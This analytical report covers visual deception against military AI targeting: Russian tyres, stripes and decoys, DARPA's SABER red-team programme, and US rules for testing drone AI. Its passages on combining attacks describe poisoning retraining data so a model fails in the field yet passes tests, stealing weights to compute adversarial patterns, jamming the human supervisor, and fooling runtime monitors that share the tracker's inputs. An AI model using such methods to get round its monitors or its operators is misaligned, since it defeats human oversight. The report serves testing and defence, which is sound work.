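Russia had used improvised visual deception before. In about August 2023, it began putting old tyres on the wings of its parked bombers and strike aircraft, and a satellite image from 28 August shows them on a Tu-95 bomber at Engels air base. Newdick's publication, The War Zone, was the first to suggest that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that identify a target by comparing a camera's view with a stored picture.

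In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that putting tyres on an aircraft's wings makes it hard for many computer vision models to recognise the aircraft from above. Newdick treats this as confirmation of Russia's purpose, but Moore's quoted words support only the narrower claim that the method can work on some models. She called it a "classic unclassified example" in a wider discussion of AI and data, and did not mention any missile that had missed because of tyres.

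Humphreys observes in the Economist article that the tyres and the stripes both cover expected features with unexpected ones. But a parked bomber is easier to disguise than a moving lorry. A weapon is likely to approach the bomber from above, so the tyres only have to change that view, whereas the lorry has to look wrong from every side. The tyres also break up the outline of the wing, while paint leaves a lorry's outline intact wherever the lorry contrasts with the road.

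The tyres may be easier to counter, however. A weapon that compares its view with a stored picture could need only one recent satellite image of the aircraft with its tyres, instead of thousands of new examples. That image would work until somebody rearranged the tyres. The attacker also knows where the aircraft is parked, so a weapon with accurate enough navigation could strike those coordinates without recognising the aircraft.

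### Decoys and the opposite error

Stripes and tyres are meant to stop software from recognising a real target, while decoys are meant to make it report a target that isn't there. According to RFE/RL, Russia has painted the outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases, hoping to divert missiles to empty concrete.

The best evidence that decoys can exhaust a defence comes from drones that deceive radar. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes the Gerbera and Parodiya, cheap Russian drones that carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly back towards its source. On radar they resemble armed Shahed drones, and media reports put them at about half of the swarms launched at Ukraine. Each costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. Ukraine responded with cheaper interceptors, including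 the $2,500 Sting, which costs the defender less than the attacker loses when it destroys an $8,000 decoy.

By the same arithmetic, a dummy lorry is harder to justify financially against a cheap strike drone. If the dummy costs $2,000 and a Hornet costs $5,000, the dummy has to draw an attack more than 40 per cent of the time to cost Ukraine more than it costs Russia. But Maurin also counts freedom of action as a benefit. A drone that hits a dummy cannot hit the fuel tanker behind it, which the Azov officer says may carry several tonnes, so a dummy could be worth using even if it loses money.

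It is much less certain whether dummies deceive recognition software. CSIS wrote in 2025 that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that can fool the human eye, but that it needs continuous updates with real data. CSIS gives no error rates for this finding, and the same study lists camouflaged targets among the things that drones still struggle to track. Maurin, by contrast, proposes that armies design deception for the whole automated chain of sensing and classification, but he describes its effect on automated classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result". At a command post near Pokrovsk in January 2025, he did observe Russian soldiers reacting to a fake radio call.

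Maurin founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys. His admission is more persuasive because evidence of success would help him sell them. He also accepts that a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label a known fake, so a new decoy may be useful only briefly. This is compatible with the CSIS finding if the software recognises familiar decoys but not new ones, though neither source provides a test that would show this.

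Retraining a detector to reject good decoys should be harder than retraining it to recognise striped lorries. With stripes, the detector only has to learn that striped and plain lorries are both lorries. To reject a decoy, it has to detect some difference between the decoy and a real lorry. At 400 metres, with the wide-angle camera from the earlier example, a lorry is about 10 pixels long, and a careful copy may show no difference at all. Poor resolution therefore makes decoys more effective, although it weakens the effect of stripes.

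The operator sees the same 10 pixels and is limited by them too. A person would recognise a striped lorry immediately, but may be no better than the software at telling whether a parked lorry is made of steel or plywood. Movement would suggest a real lorry, since most dummies stay where they are, and so would the heat of a running engine, but a real lorry may also be parked with its engine cold.

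## DARPA's red team for military AI

No one has published a field test of a printed pattern, or of Russia's striped paint, against a military drone's software. DARPA wants its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to make such tests routine. The programme pays for a red team, which attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. The team is to attack a self-driving ground vehicle and then a drone. The known contracts date from early 2026. By early December neither DARPA nor its contractors appeared to have published any results, and the drone exercise was not due until 2027.

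### From the laboratory to the field

DARPA announced the programme on 29 January 2025 in *Future Program* (2025) and gave the details on 12 March in its solicitation for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). The programme starts from the criticism that most experimenters in earlier research had full access to the model and complete control over its input. DARPA calls it an open question whether attacks do as much damage in practice, where light, weather, distance and viewing angle keep changing and the attacker first has to get hold of the model. The roof patterns of Hartnett and colleagues, for example, failed outdoors.

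In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a briefing for bidders, Nathaniel Bastian (2025), the army lieutenant colonel in charge of the programme, compares security testing for AI with that for ordinary computer systems. The Pentagon tests a system's computer security in six steps, from understanding the requirements to a final assessment in which a red team behaves like an enemy. Some of this is developmental testing, which engineers do while they build the system, and the rest is operational testing, in which its users try it under realistic conditions. For attacks on AI, Bastian found only rough versions of the early steps, such as looking for weaknesses in isolated components. There were no adequate tools for a red team, and no procedures, test ground or guidelines for certifying the team.

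Bastian was launching a programme, which gave him a reason to describe the gap as complete, and there may be classified tests he could not mention in public. Test manuals do call for adversarial testing, but that requirement doesn't provide the tools or people to carry it out.

### What GARD built

DARPA had already run a programme on this problem, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). When it launched GARD, DARPA (2019) said that existing defences protected only against specific attacks defined in advance. An enemy could get around them by choosing a different attack.

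GARD's best-known products are free to the public. DARPA (2021) describes Armory as a virtual platform on which researchers can test a defence against known attacks, then change the scenario and test again. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside GARD. The library covers attacks that alter inputs, poison training data, copy models or recover information about their training data. DARPA also lists APRICOT, a dataset of about 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patterns in ordinary surroundings. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that ways of defending an already trained model were "brand new" (*DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*).

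DARPA planned to wind down GARD in fiscal year 2024. By then, according to DefenseScoop (2024), some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which promotes the use of AI across the department.

These tools make it much easier to compare defences fairly, because everyone can run the same attack on the same images. But a photograph doesn't capture how the view changes as a drone turns, and in a virtual test the experimenter chooses how much access the attacker has. SABER is meant to address these limitations, but it doesn't continue GARD's work on defences. DARPA told bidders in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that it was interested in assessing vulnerability and not in defence, although the red team would give feedback to the teams whose systems it attacked. SABER will therefore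 show whether a GARD defence works in the field only if one of those systems happens to use it.

### A ground vehicle and a drone

Both systems already exist, and DARPA chose the kind that armed forces could deploy within one to three years. In a question to DARPA, one bidder described them as a RACER vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. RACER was DARPA's programme for fast autonomous off-road driving. DARPA answered the question without correcting the description. The solicitation gives a longer list of likely sensors for the ground vehicle, and Bastian marks the drone's thermal camera as optional.

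| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Likely sensors | Colour and thermal cameras, lidar, radar, satellite positioning | Colour camera, perhaps thermal |
| Task | Cross rough terrain to a set point | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission despite jamming |
| Red team's aim | Lower the average speed | Make more missions fail |
| Programme months | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |
| Expected site | Seattle | West Point, New York |

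An attacker should find it easier to put a misleading object in front of the vehicle than in front of the drone. According to Bastian's briefing, the vehicle moves in two dimensions along predictable paths, whereas the drone can approach from any direction, so a printed pattern has to work from many more angles. But the drone has fewer kinds of sensor to deceive.

In each exercise, contractors develop the attacks, a government team plans the exercise and carries out the attacks, and the vehicle and the drone come from the teams that built them. The contractors and the government team together form the red team.

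### Combining attacks

The red team can use physical objects, inputs computed to make a model err, computer intrusion and electronic warfare. Bastian marks eight weak points on a diagram of a drone's software and data supply. Most are open to familiar attacks, such as altering the scene, poisoning the training data and copying the model, but they also include the link that carries sensor data and the feed of images to the running model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that security work had been "overly focused on the model" and had neglected the rest of the system.

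The main novelty is combining different kinds of attack. An intruder who steals the model's weights can compute a printed pattern that fools it more effectively. Jamming can cut off the drone's human operator, who might otherwise have noticed that the software was following the wrong object. DARPA also describes an intruder who alters the images used for retraining, so that the model does badly in one kind of environment but still performs well on test ranges.

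Every red-team attack has to do its damage through the AI. The team may break into the vehicle's computer to corrupt the data from its cameras, but it may not take over the steering. If it could, the exercise would mostly measure ordinary computer security, which the Pentagon already tests.

In the solicitation, DARPA promises the red team no passwords, model weights or pre-installed back doors. But in its answers to bidders, DARPA says it will experiment with white-box, grey-box, black-box and hidden-box access. Grey-box normally means partial knowledge of the model. DARPA doesn't define hidden-box, but the bidder who asked called it "no box", which suggests an attacker who cannot submit images and see the results. The solicitation and the answers are compatible if the government team releases extra information only for certain runs.

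Varying the red team's access to the model's weights would show how much capturing a drone helps an attacker. If an attack succeeds only with the weights, the owner has good reason to spend money on encryption and on erasing models from lost drones. If it works almost as well without them, secrecy offers little protection, and the money would be better spent on improving the model or adding another sensor.

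### When fooling one sensor is not enough

When one bidder asked whether the red team could concentrate on a single sensor, DARPA replied that the team would have to consider effects on several. A second sensor may detect what the first has missed, although the infrared and fusion results described earlier show that one object can sometimes deceive two kinds of camera.

Even an attack that deceives every sensor may only delay the mission. According to *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* in Inside Unmanned Systems, RACER's software becomes more cautious when conditions look unusual, changing its speed and path according to how uncertain it is. If a vehicle normally crosses 5 kilometres at 8 metres per second, the trip takes 625 seconds. A false obstacle that slows it to 2 metres per second for 200 metres would make it arrive 75 seconds late, which may or may not matter depending on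 the mission.

A drone can pass over a target more than once. If a pattern hides a lorry on 60 per cent of passes, and the passes are independent, a drone with time for three will miss the lorry on all of them in 22 per cent of missions. As with striped paint, the passes probably aren't independent. If a miss on one pass always meant a miss on all three, the figure would stay at 60 per cent. Testers can't distinguish these cases if they count only the frames or passes in which the detector fails.

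DARPA told bidders that the red team's success would depend on degrading both the system and the decisions of a human "on-the-loop", who supervises the software and can intervene. An operator may catch what the software misses, as with the striped lorries.

Deceiving one sensor can ruin a mission if no other sensor does the same job. For example, a drone that recognises its target correctly but has the wrong reading of its own position will send its operator the wrong coordinates.

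### Scoring the attackers

DARPA measures the programme's progress with a formula for the red team's effectiveness:

ARTE = 1/(θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled between zero and one. The θ values are weights that add up to one and reflect how much each factor matters in a particular exercise. A quick, cheap and damaging attack makes all three terms small, which gives a high score.

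Suppose a drone completes 90 per cent of its missions normally and 70 per cent under attack, so that P is 0.78. If performance has a weight of one half, time and cost have a quarter each, and T and C are both 0.6, the score is 1.45. DARPA wants the score at the end of each nine-month exercise to be 40 per cent above the first result, which here means 2.03. The red team could reach that by cutting T and C to about 0.21, without causing any more missions to fail.

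That result would still matter, since an enemy is more likely to use a cheap, quick attack. But a commander couldn't tell from the score alone how often the drone fails. The vehicle's score also couldn't be compared directly with the drone's, because DARPA may change the weights between exercises and will decide how to scale time and cost after each first experiment.

The briefing contains a different and apparently mistaken version of P for drones. Bastian divides the mission failure rate under attack by the success rate without an attack. In the example, 30 per cent divided by 90 per cent gives 0.33. If a stronger attack made 60 per cent of missions fail, P would rise to 0.67, lowering the red team's score. The solicitation's ratio would correctly fall from 0.78 to 0.44.

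A rising score also wouldn't prove that the new tools were responsible. The red team uses only existing techniques in the first month and the contractors' new ones in the third, sixth and ninth months, when it will also know the vehicle or drone much better. DARPA could separate the two effects by having the team repeat its old attacks in the ninth month, or by bringing in a second team of equal experience without the new tools, but the published plans mention neither.

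### Contracts and schedule

Three contracts are public. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in March that Lockheed Martin's is worth $4.7 million and BAE Systems' is worth $3.9 million. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), the record of the Lockheed contract, lists 51 bids. In the award notice for BAE, reproduced in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), DARPA says it is paying the company's costs instead of a fixed price because the research is too uncertain to price in advance.

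In May, Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced a two-year contract worth $4 million. It leads the work on physical attacks and will take part in field tests. Kitware also promises techniques to protect against attacks, although DARPA had told bidders it was not interested in defence. The company may mean that finding a weakness helps others to fix it.

DARPA had told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but the Lockheed and BAE contracts run from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. If the planned 24 months began in February 2026, the ground exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. Each exercise consists of four experiments of about a week each. By early December 2026, the red team should have attacked the ground vehicle three times and not yet attacked the drone. This schedule is inferred from the contracts,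 and DARPA has not publicly confirmed that any experiment took place.

The lack of published results is weak evidence of how the work is going, because participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance and DARPA has to approve any publication. The agency may never release failure rates for a vehicle or drone that American forces intend to use. The procedures and tools could still reach other testers, since Bastian told SIGNAL Media that the programme's partners included the Pentagon's operational test office, Cyber Command and the National Security Agency. A longer-term goal in his briefing is software that recommends which attacks to try on a given system, so that testers don't have to choose at random.

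### A trial of a surveillance drone

A hypothetical trial shows how much flying an army would need to establish clearly whether a computed pattern on a lorry's roof can make a surveillance drone's mission fail. The drone has 15 minutes to search a square kilometre for the lorry and report its position to within 20 metres. An operator watches the video and can order another look. The mission fails if the drone doesn't report the lorry in time, reports a different vehicle or gives a position more than 20 metres off. The testers agree on this definition before the first flight so that nobody can adjust it to suit the results.

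The test flights are done in matched pairs. For both flights, the lorry stands in the same place and the drone starts from the same point, with as little time as possible in between. The lorry's roof carries the computed pattern on one flight and an ordinary printed panel of the same size on the other. A bare roof would be a poor comparison because random patterns alone lowered detection in several studies of aerial detectors. A coin toss decides which panel goes first. A different operator supervises the second flight because the first already knows where the lorry is.

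Suppose the true failure rate is 10 per cent with the ordinary panel and 30 per cent with the computed one. If the testers treat the two sets of flights as independent, the number they need in each set is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. Using 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5 per cent, and using 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The result is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.21)/0.04 = 58.8, so the trial needs 59 flights with each panel, or 118 in all. A more cautious exact calculation gives about 70 flights per panel.

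A larger difference takes fewer flights to detect. The same formula gives 196 flights with each panel for telling 10 per cent from 20 per cent, and 17 for telling 10 per cent from 50 per cent.

Matching flights in pairs can reduce the number needed. In the best case, wind, trees and light account for all the ordinary failures, so every flight that fails with the ordinary panel would also fail with the computed one. The outcomes within a pair would then differ only when the computed pattern caused the failure, which would happen in 20 per cent of pairs. Six such pairs, with none the other way round, would be convincing, because chance alone would put all six in the same direction only about 3 per cent of the time. The testers would need 38 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of seeing at least six. Real pairs never match this well, so the testers would actually need between 38 and about 65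 pairs.

A much smaller trial, with ten flights of each kind, could easily mislead the army. The expected result is one failure with the ordinary panel and three with the computed pattern, which is too small a difference to rule out chance. In almost one such trial in five, the computed pattern would cause no more failures than the ordinary panel, and the army might wrongly conclude that its drone was safe.

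A week is barely long enough for one comparison. The 118 flights come to 17 a day, and at half an hour each, including preparation, they would occupy one drone for eight and a half hours a day. To compare four levels of access, the red team would need 59 flights at each level and 59 with the ordinary panel, or 42 a day. Several drones could share the work, but SABER's week-long experiments seem better suited to finding serious weaknesses than to measuring moderate ones precisely.

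The red team also has to stop improving its pattern before the counted flights begin, and the drone's developers have to leave its software unchanged. Otherwise the failure rate changes during the trial, and the average doesn't describe any particular attack. Between experiments, SABER encourages the team to improve its attacks using what it learned in each round. This helps the team discover attacks, but the testers then need new flights to measure them.

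Each flight should also produce a record of what every sensor and program reported. If the detector found the lorry but the operator dismissed the alert, a more robust detector would not have prevented the failure. Because all the flights use one pattern in one landscape, the measured rate might not hold in snow or against an enemy with a better pattern.

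## American and British rules for testing AI-guided weapons

American rules require realistic testing of AI-guided weapons against enemy countermeasures. Since December 2024, they have also required some tests to include attempts to deceive the AI. None of the published rules sets a maximum mission failure rate or explicitly requires a flight against a deceptive pattern the developers have never seen. British policy covers a wider range of systems and puts more emphasis on who is accountable for the risk, but it also lets each project choose its trials.

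The main American text is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds the whole department, including the armed forces, but it is internal policy that the department can change without Congress. A hypothetical American strike drone illustrates how the directive works. Its operator locks the small quadcopter onto a lorry 500 metres away just before the radio link fails.

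### Which drones need senior approval

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon may use software to home in on targets, but it is intended to attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The example drone is therefore semi-autonomous, even though nobody controls the last 500 metres of its flight.

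Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials twice, before formal development and again before entering service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve entry into service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles.

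A software update could make the example drone autonomous without any change to its airframe or camera. If engineers added a program that searched a road and chose a lorry by itself, as the Swedish drone chose an armoured vehicle, the drone would need senior approval, even if it kept its original target lock as a second mode.

Groups of targets are harder to classify. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent to attack a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones could then hunt for the individual tanks and still count as semi-autonomous. The article also says it is unclear how specific a group has to be, but the directive partly settles this. Neither a general class of targets nor a particular model of tank counts as a specific group,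 so an operator can't tell a semi-autonomous drone to attack any tank it finds.

A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if its designers intended it to hit only targets selected by an operator, however easily an enemy can mislead it. If a shadow or a pattern makes the target lock jump from a lorry to a bus, the software has in effect selected a new target, but the drone still counts as semi-autonomous. A serious weakness in its tracker would therefore not trigger a senior review.

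The directive does not apply to unarmed aircraft, such as a surveillance drone that follows a person, which is the military drone most similar to the ones in the umbrella tests. The directive also exempts munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones. This exemption would probably cover a fibre-optic drone that a pilot steers all the way to impact, but that matters less here because no software follows the target.

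### What the directive requires of a test

The example drone must still be tested, even though it avoids the senior review. Directive 3000.09 requires developmental and operational testing for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the department buys them. It also requires verification and validation, which check that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose. Together, these tests and checks must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against adaptive enemies who take realistic and practicable countermeasures.

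A printed panel or umbrella is clearly practicable, since it is cheap and one person can carry it. It is more debatable whether it is a realistic threat. A test planner could cite the Californian desert trial, in which every roof pattern failed, to justify leaving patterns out, or the umbrella flights to justify including them. The word "adaptive" favours including them, because it implies that an enemy who fails with one design will try another.

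The directive lists decoys, spoofing and other enemy countermeasures among the possible causes of failure. It requires the services to minimise failures, which here means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. An unintended engagement is an attack on people or objects that commanders did not mean to hit, such as when a pattern diverts the drone from a lorry to a bus. A pattern that sends the drone into an empty field also makes it fail, but this part of the directive gives less weight to that outcome.

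For AI, testing has to confirm that the system is robust "according to design requirements", so the people who write those requirements largely decide how robust it must be. If they ask for a detector that can find lorries in rain, dust and darkness but don't mention deliberate deception, the drone could satisfy this clause without being tested against an adversarial pattern. Another clause requires the armed services to design AI weapons that are resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing. That gives them good reason to write a requirement covering deception, but it doesn't define how much resilience is enough.

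Testers also have to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new data. For the example drone, they could give the developers pictures of lorries in unfamiliar paint and time how long they take to produce a detector that recognises them. This would be a good test of how quickly an army could respond to a tactic like Russia's striped lorries, if the testers also tried the new detector on plain ones.

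The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the testing requirements, so a drone that skips the review must still be tested. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver will last.

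### The update due in September 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June, which made the update due on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December. It may have issued one privately, so outsiders cannot tell whether the testing rules have changed since the 2023 version, the latest they can examine.

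The memorandum also requires national security agencies to use AI that is reliable and robust, and to test it rigorously. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. This definition is broader than the directive's reference to design requirements, and could easily apply to a lorry painted in a way the designers never expected. But the memorandum doesn't specify what level of performance must be maintained.

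Within 120 days, or by 3 October, the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence had to submit more detailed standard methods for testing AI in national security and develop basic security practices for it. The memorandum also called for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provided the money. None of this work appears to be public, and the memorandum requires publication of the test methods only "where appropriate".

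Congress may write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would do so, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, and would also require the Pentagon to report incidents and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. A rule limited to fully autonomous weapons would not apply to the example drone, although it too could kill the wrong people if its target lock were misled.

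The directive's 2023 text requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it allows weapons that choose their own targets after approval. Testers therefore can't assume that an operator will be watching when a detector makes a mistake. A defence official described a stricter rule to NOTUS, saying that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop.

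### What operational testers have to try

More specific rules took effect on 9 December 2024 with Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). It covers unarmed systems as well as weapons, so it would apply to a surveillance drone that the department bought through its acquisition system. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as most detectors do. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test methods mature. The manual would therefore only partly cover a drone with an ordinary detector and a steering program trained by reinforcement learning.

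The manual's strongest requirement on adversarial attack applies to live-fire testing, which traditionally means firing real weapons at real equipment to see what survives. For AI systems, this testing must include data poisoning and evasion. The manual defines evasion broadly enough to include an umbrella that makes a tracker draw its box in the wrong place. Tests of the model on its own "may" examine performance under adversarial attack, but the manual does not require them to.

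It would make more sense to require both tests on stored images and live tests. A team can try thousands of attacks on stored images before choosing a few to print and test in flight. A team that starts with live tests can try only a few patterns, and if they all fail, it won't know whether the model is robust or the patterns were poor.

The required attacks also include "extraction", which in AI security usually means copying a model or recovering information about it. The manual's glossary instead defines it as using AI to retrieve information from data, which is ordinary data analysis. This is probably a drafting mistake, but a test team that followed the definition literally could meet the requirement without checking whether an enemy could recover the model from a captured drone.

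Manual 5000.101 is more precise about test data. Developers train the model on one set of images and tune it on another. They give the testers a third set so that both sides measure performance the same way. The testers also keep an independent set that the developers never see and that shares no images with the others. This set must include some out-of-distribution examples and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs.

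If a detector finds 95 per cent of the lorries in the shared images but only 60 per cent in an independent set with unfamiliar paint and printed panels, it probably depends too much on how lorries usually look. Keeping the independent set secret matters because developers who knew its patterns could train the detector to ignore only those.

Testers must also get access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and under the manual they should seek access to the trained parameters through the contract. With the parameters, a red team could compute adversarial patterns against the exact model on the drone, as an enemy might after capturing one. DARPA has not promised SABER's red team this access.

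The model must also be tested as part of the complete system, including any effects of compressing it for different hardware. This matters for cheap drones. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32 cuts a model to a quarter of its size, but the rounding slightly changes its outputs. A pattern that narrowly fails to fool the developer's full-size model could therefore fool the compressed version on the drone.

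### An emulated enemy during a real mission

The US Department of Defense's Manual 5000.99, *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), explains how to test a system under attack. In a cooperative test, the system's owner and the testers agree on the conditions and look for weaknesses. In an adversarial test, a team acting as the enemy attacks the system while a military unit uses it on a mission.

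The manual tells operational testers to use known and newly discovered weaknesses to try to disrupt the mission. If a cooperative test revealed a pattern that fooled the example drone's tracker, the testers would have reason to try it while a unit was flying the drone, which would be a closed-loop test.

Whether testers would try a computed pattern depends on how planners define the threat. Under the manual, testers are to represent the enemy's most likely and most dangerous "validated" courses of action, based on current intelligence. Stripes and decoys should qualify, since Russia already uses them, but a computed pattern might not, because no army is publicly known to have used one against a drone. Planners could still include it as another relevant threat, but the manual doesn't require them to look for methods that intelligence agencies haven't seen.

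The manual lists "AI-based threats", but that phrase more naturally describes an enemy that uses AI than an attack on one's own AI. The manual also says the National Security Agency must certify red teams that attack the department's computer networks. There is no similar requirement for teams that attack a drone's vision, which is consistent with Bastian's complaint that the Pentagon had no guidelines for certifying such a team.

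The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve these test plans for programmes on the director's oversight list. A cheap drone may not be on the list, which would give the service buying it more freedom over the plan. The Pentagon also cut the director's office in 2025, leaving it with far fewer staff, and some of the work may move elsewhere. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* names a new joint task force as the body to watch for operational testing of autonomous systems.

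### Retraining and monitoring after fielding

A drone that passes its tests may carry a different model a month later. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate verification and testing of changes made after the first operational test, to make sure that critical safety features still work. The director can also order extra tests for each new "operating state", which the directive defines as a description of the system's status. Searching, tracking and diving could each be a state. Retraining the detector might not create a new one, even if it changed which vehicles the drone recognised. In that case, the rule on new operating states would not apply, though the general duty to test changes would.

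Manual 5000.101 requires test plans to explain when, how and how often developers train the model, and which tests they repeat after retraining. It also warns that training on the same data more than once can produce different models. A pattern that failed against one version could therefore work against the next, even if the training data stayed the same.

Testers can repeat some checks quickly. If they digitally added 20 known patterns to each of 500 pictures of lorries, they would have 10,000 images. A computer that takes 30 milliseconds per image could run a new detector on all of them in five minutes, which would show whether an old weakness had returned. To look for new weaknesses, the team would have to compute fresh patterns against each new model, which takes longer, then print the most promising ones and test them in drone flights.

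The presidential memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on unless the government knows of the change and approves it. A drone maker could still prepare frequent updates, but it would need approval before sending a substantially different detector to drones in service.

Under the manual, once a system is in service, testers should support monitoring that can raise an alert, switch off a function or restore an earlier version of the software. They must also make it possible to detect data drift, a gradual change in what the system encounters. A surveillance drone can bring back video to compare with the training images, but a strike drone that has lost its link usually leaves no record unless another drone films the attack.

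Some Pentagon projects don't seem to have settled how they will monitor deployed AI systems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Officials from four said their requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI.

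Those principles come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, distinguished the memo from a formal instruction. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, and ten are too few to give a rate for the whole department. But monitoring has to be planned before a system enters service, for example by deciding what the drone will record, and officials who don't know whether monitoring will happen are unlikely to have prepared for it.

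### Advice for developers

The Pentagon's developmental-testing office published two guidebooks in 2025, one on AI-enabled systems and one on autonomous systems. Both are advisory, so a programme can use other methods as long as it meets the directive and manuals.

One of the methods is adversarial testing, in which engineers search for inputs or situations that make a system fail. Random testing is a poor way to find rare weaknesses. If a tracker failed at only one in 10,000 combinations of distance, angle and light, 1,000 random trials would have less than a 10 per cent chance of including one. A search program can instead start with a combination that slightly reduces the tracker's confidence, make small changes and keep those that reduce it further. This can show that a weakness exists, but not how often an enemy or ordinary weather would trigger it.

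Continuous testing means repeating tests throughout development and service instead of waiting for one large trial at the end. It suits a detector that changes every few weeks. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compares Pentagon policy with the iterative testing at leading companies and recommends something similar for weapons in general. However, developers who see the same test repeatedly may gradually tune the detector to it. The independent images in Manual 5000.101 can guard against this if the testers regularly replace some of them.

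Runtime assurance protects a system while it operates. The AI controls the drone as long as the drone stays within set limits, and a simpler program monitors its course. Just before the drone would cross a limit, the monitor hands control to a basic backup that might make it hover or climb. The F-16 fighter has a similar system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Engineers can check a monitor's few rules much more thoroughly than a neural network with millions of parameters.

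For example, suppose a drone following a person must stay at least 5 metres away. It is flying forward at 5 metres per second, needs 0.2 seconds to react and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It travels 1 metre before it starts to brake and another 5²/(2·4) = 3.1 metres before it stops. The monitor therefore has to take over when the person is about 9.1 metres away.

With a working laser rangefinder, the monitor would stop the drone in time even if an umbrella had fooled the tracker. If the monitor instead calculated distance from the tracker's box around the person, it could fail together with the tracker. If the box were half its proper height, the monitor would calculate a distance of 9.1 metres when the person was 4.6 metres away, and the drone would stop less than half a metre from the person. Runtime assurance is therefore much more useful against adversarial manipulation if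 the monitor has its own source of information.

A monitor can't keep a strike drone a minimum distance from its target, but it can limit how long and where the drone flies. At 20 metres per second, the example drone should reach the lorry 25 seconds after it locks on. The monitor could abort the attack after 30 seconds, or if the drone left a corridor 100 metres wide. This would help meet the directive's requirement that a weapon stop or ask its operator for input when it can't complete an attack within the intended time and area. But if the lock jumped to a bus 20 metres from the lorry, the drone would still arrive on time and within the corridor, so the monitor would not abort the attack.

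### Would the umbrella be part of the test?

The American rules would allow testing a surveillance drone against something like the FlyTrap umbrella, and they nearly require it. The directive covers the drone only if it is armed, but both manuals cover it if the department buys it through the acquisition system.

| Text | Status | Unarmed follow drone | Tests involving deception |
|---|---|---|---|
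| Directive 3000.09 | Binding | Not covered | Realistic countermeasures by an adaptive enemy |
| Manual 5000.101 | Binding, with optional parts | Covered | Required in live-fire tests, optional for the model alone |
| Manual 5000.99 | Binding | Covered | Emulated enemy during a mission |
| 2025 guidebooks | Advice | Relevant | Search for inputs that cause failure |

Manual 5000.101 requires evasion attacks, and Manual 5000.99 requires adversarial tests during a mission. Together, they strongly support testing a flying drone with a deceptive object. But neither requires the object to be a printed pattern, or requires that the drone's developers not know the pattern in advance. The rule that keeps test data from the developers applies to sets of images, so a test team would have to decide to treat physical patterns the same way. A team could therefore comply by flying the drone past a familiar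 decoy, and learn very little about how it would respond to an umbrella printed with an unfamiliar pattern.

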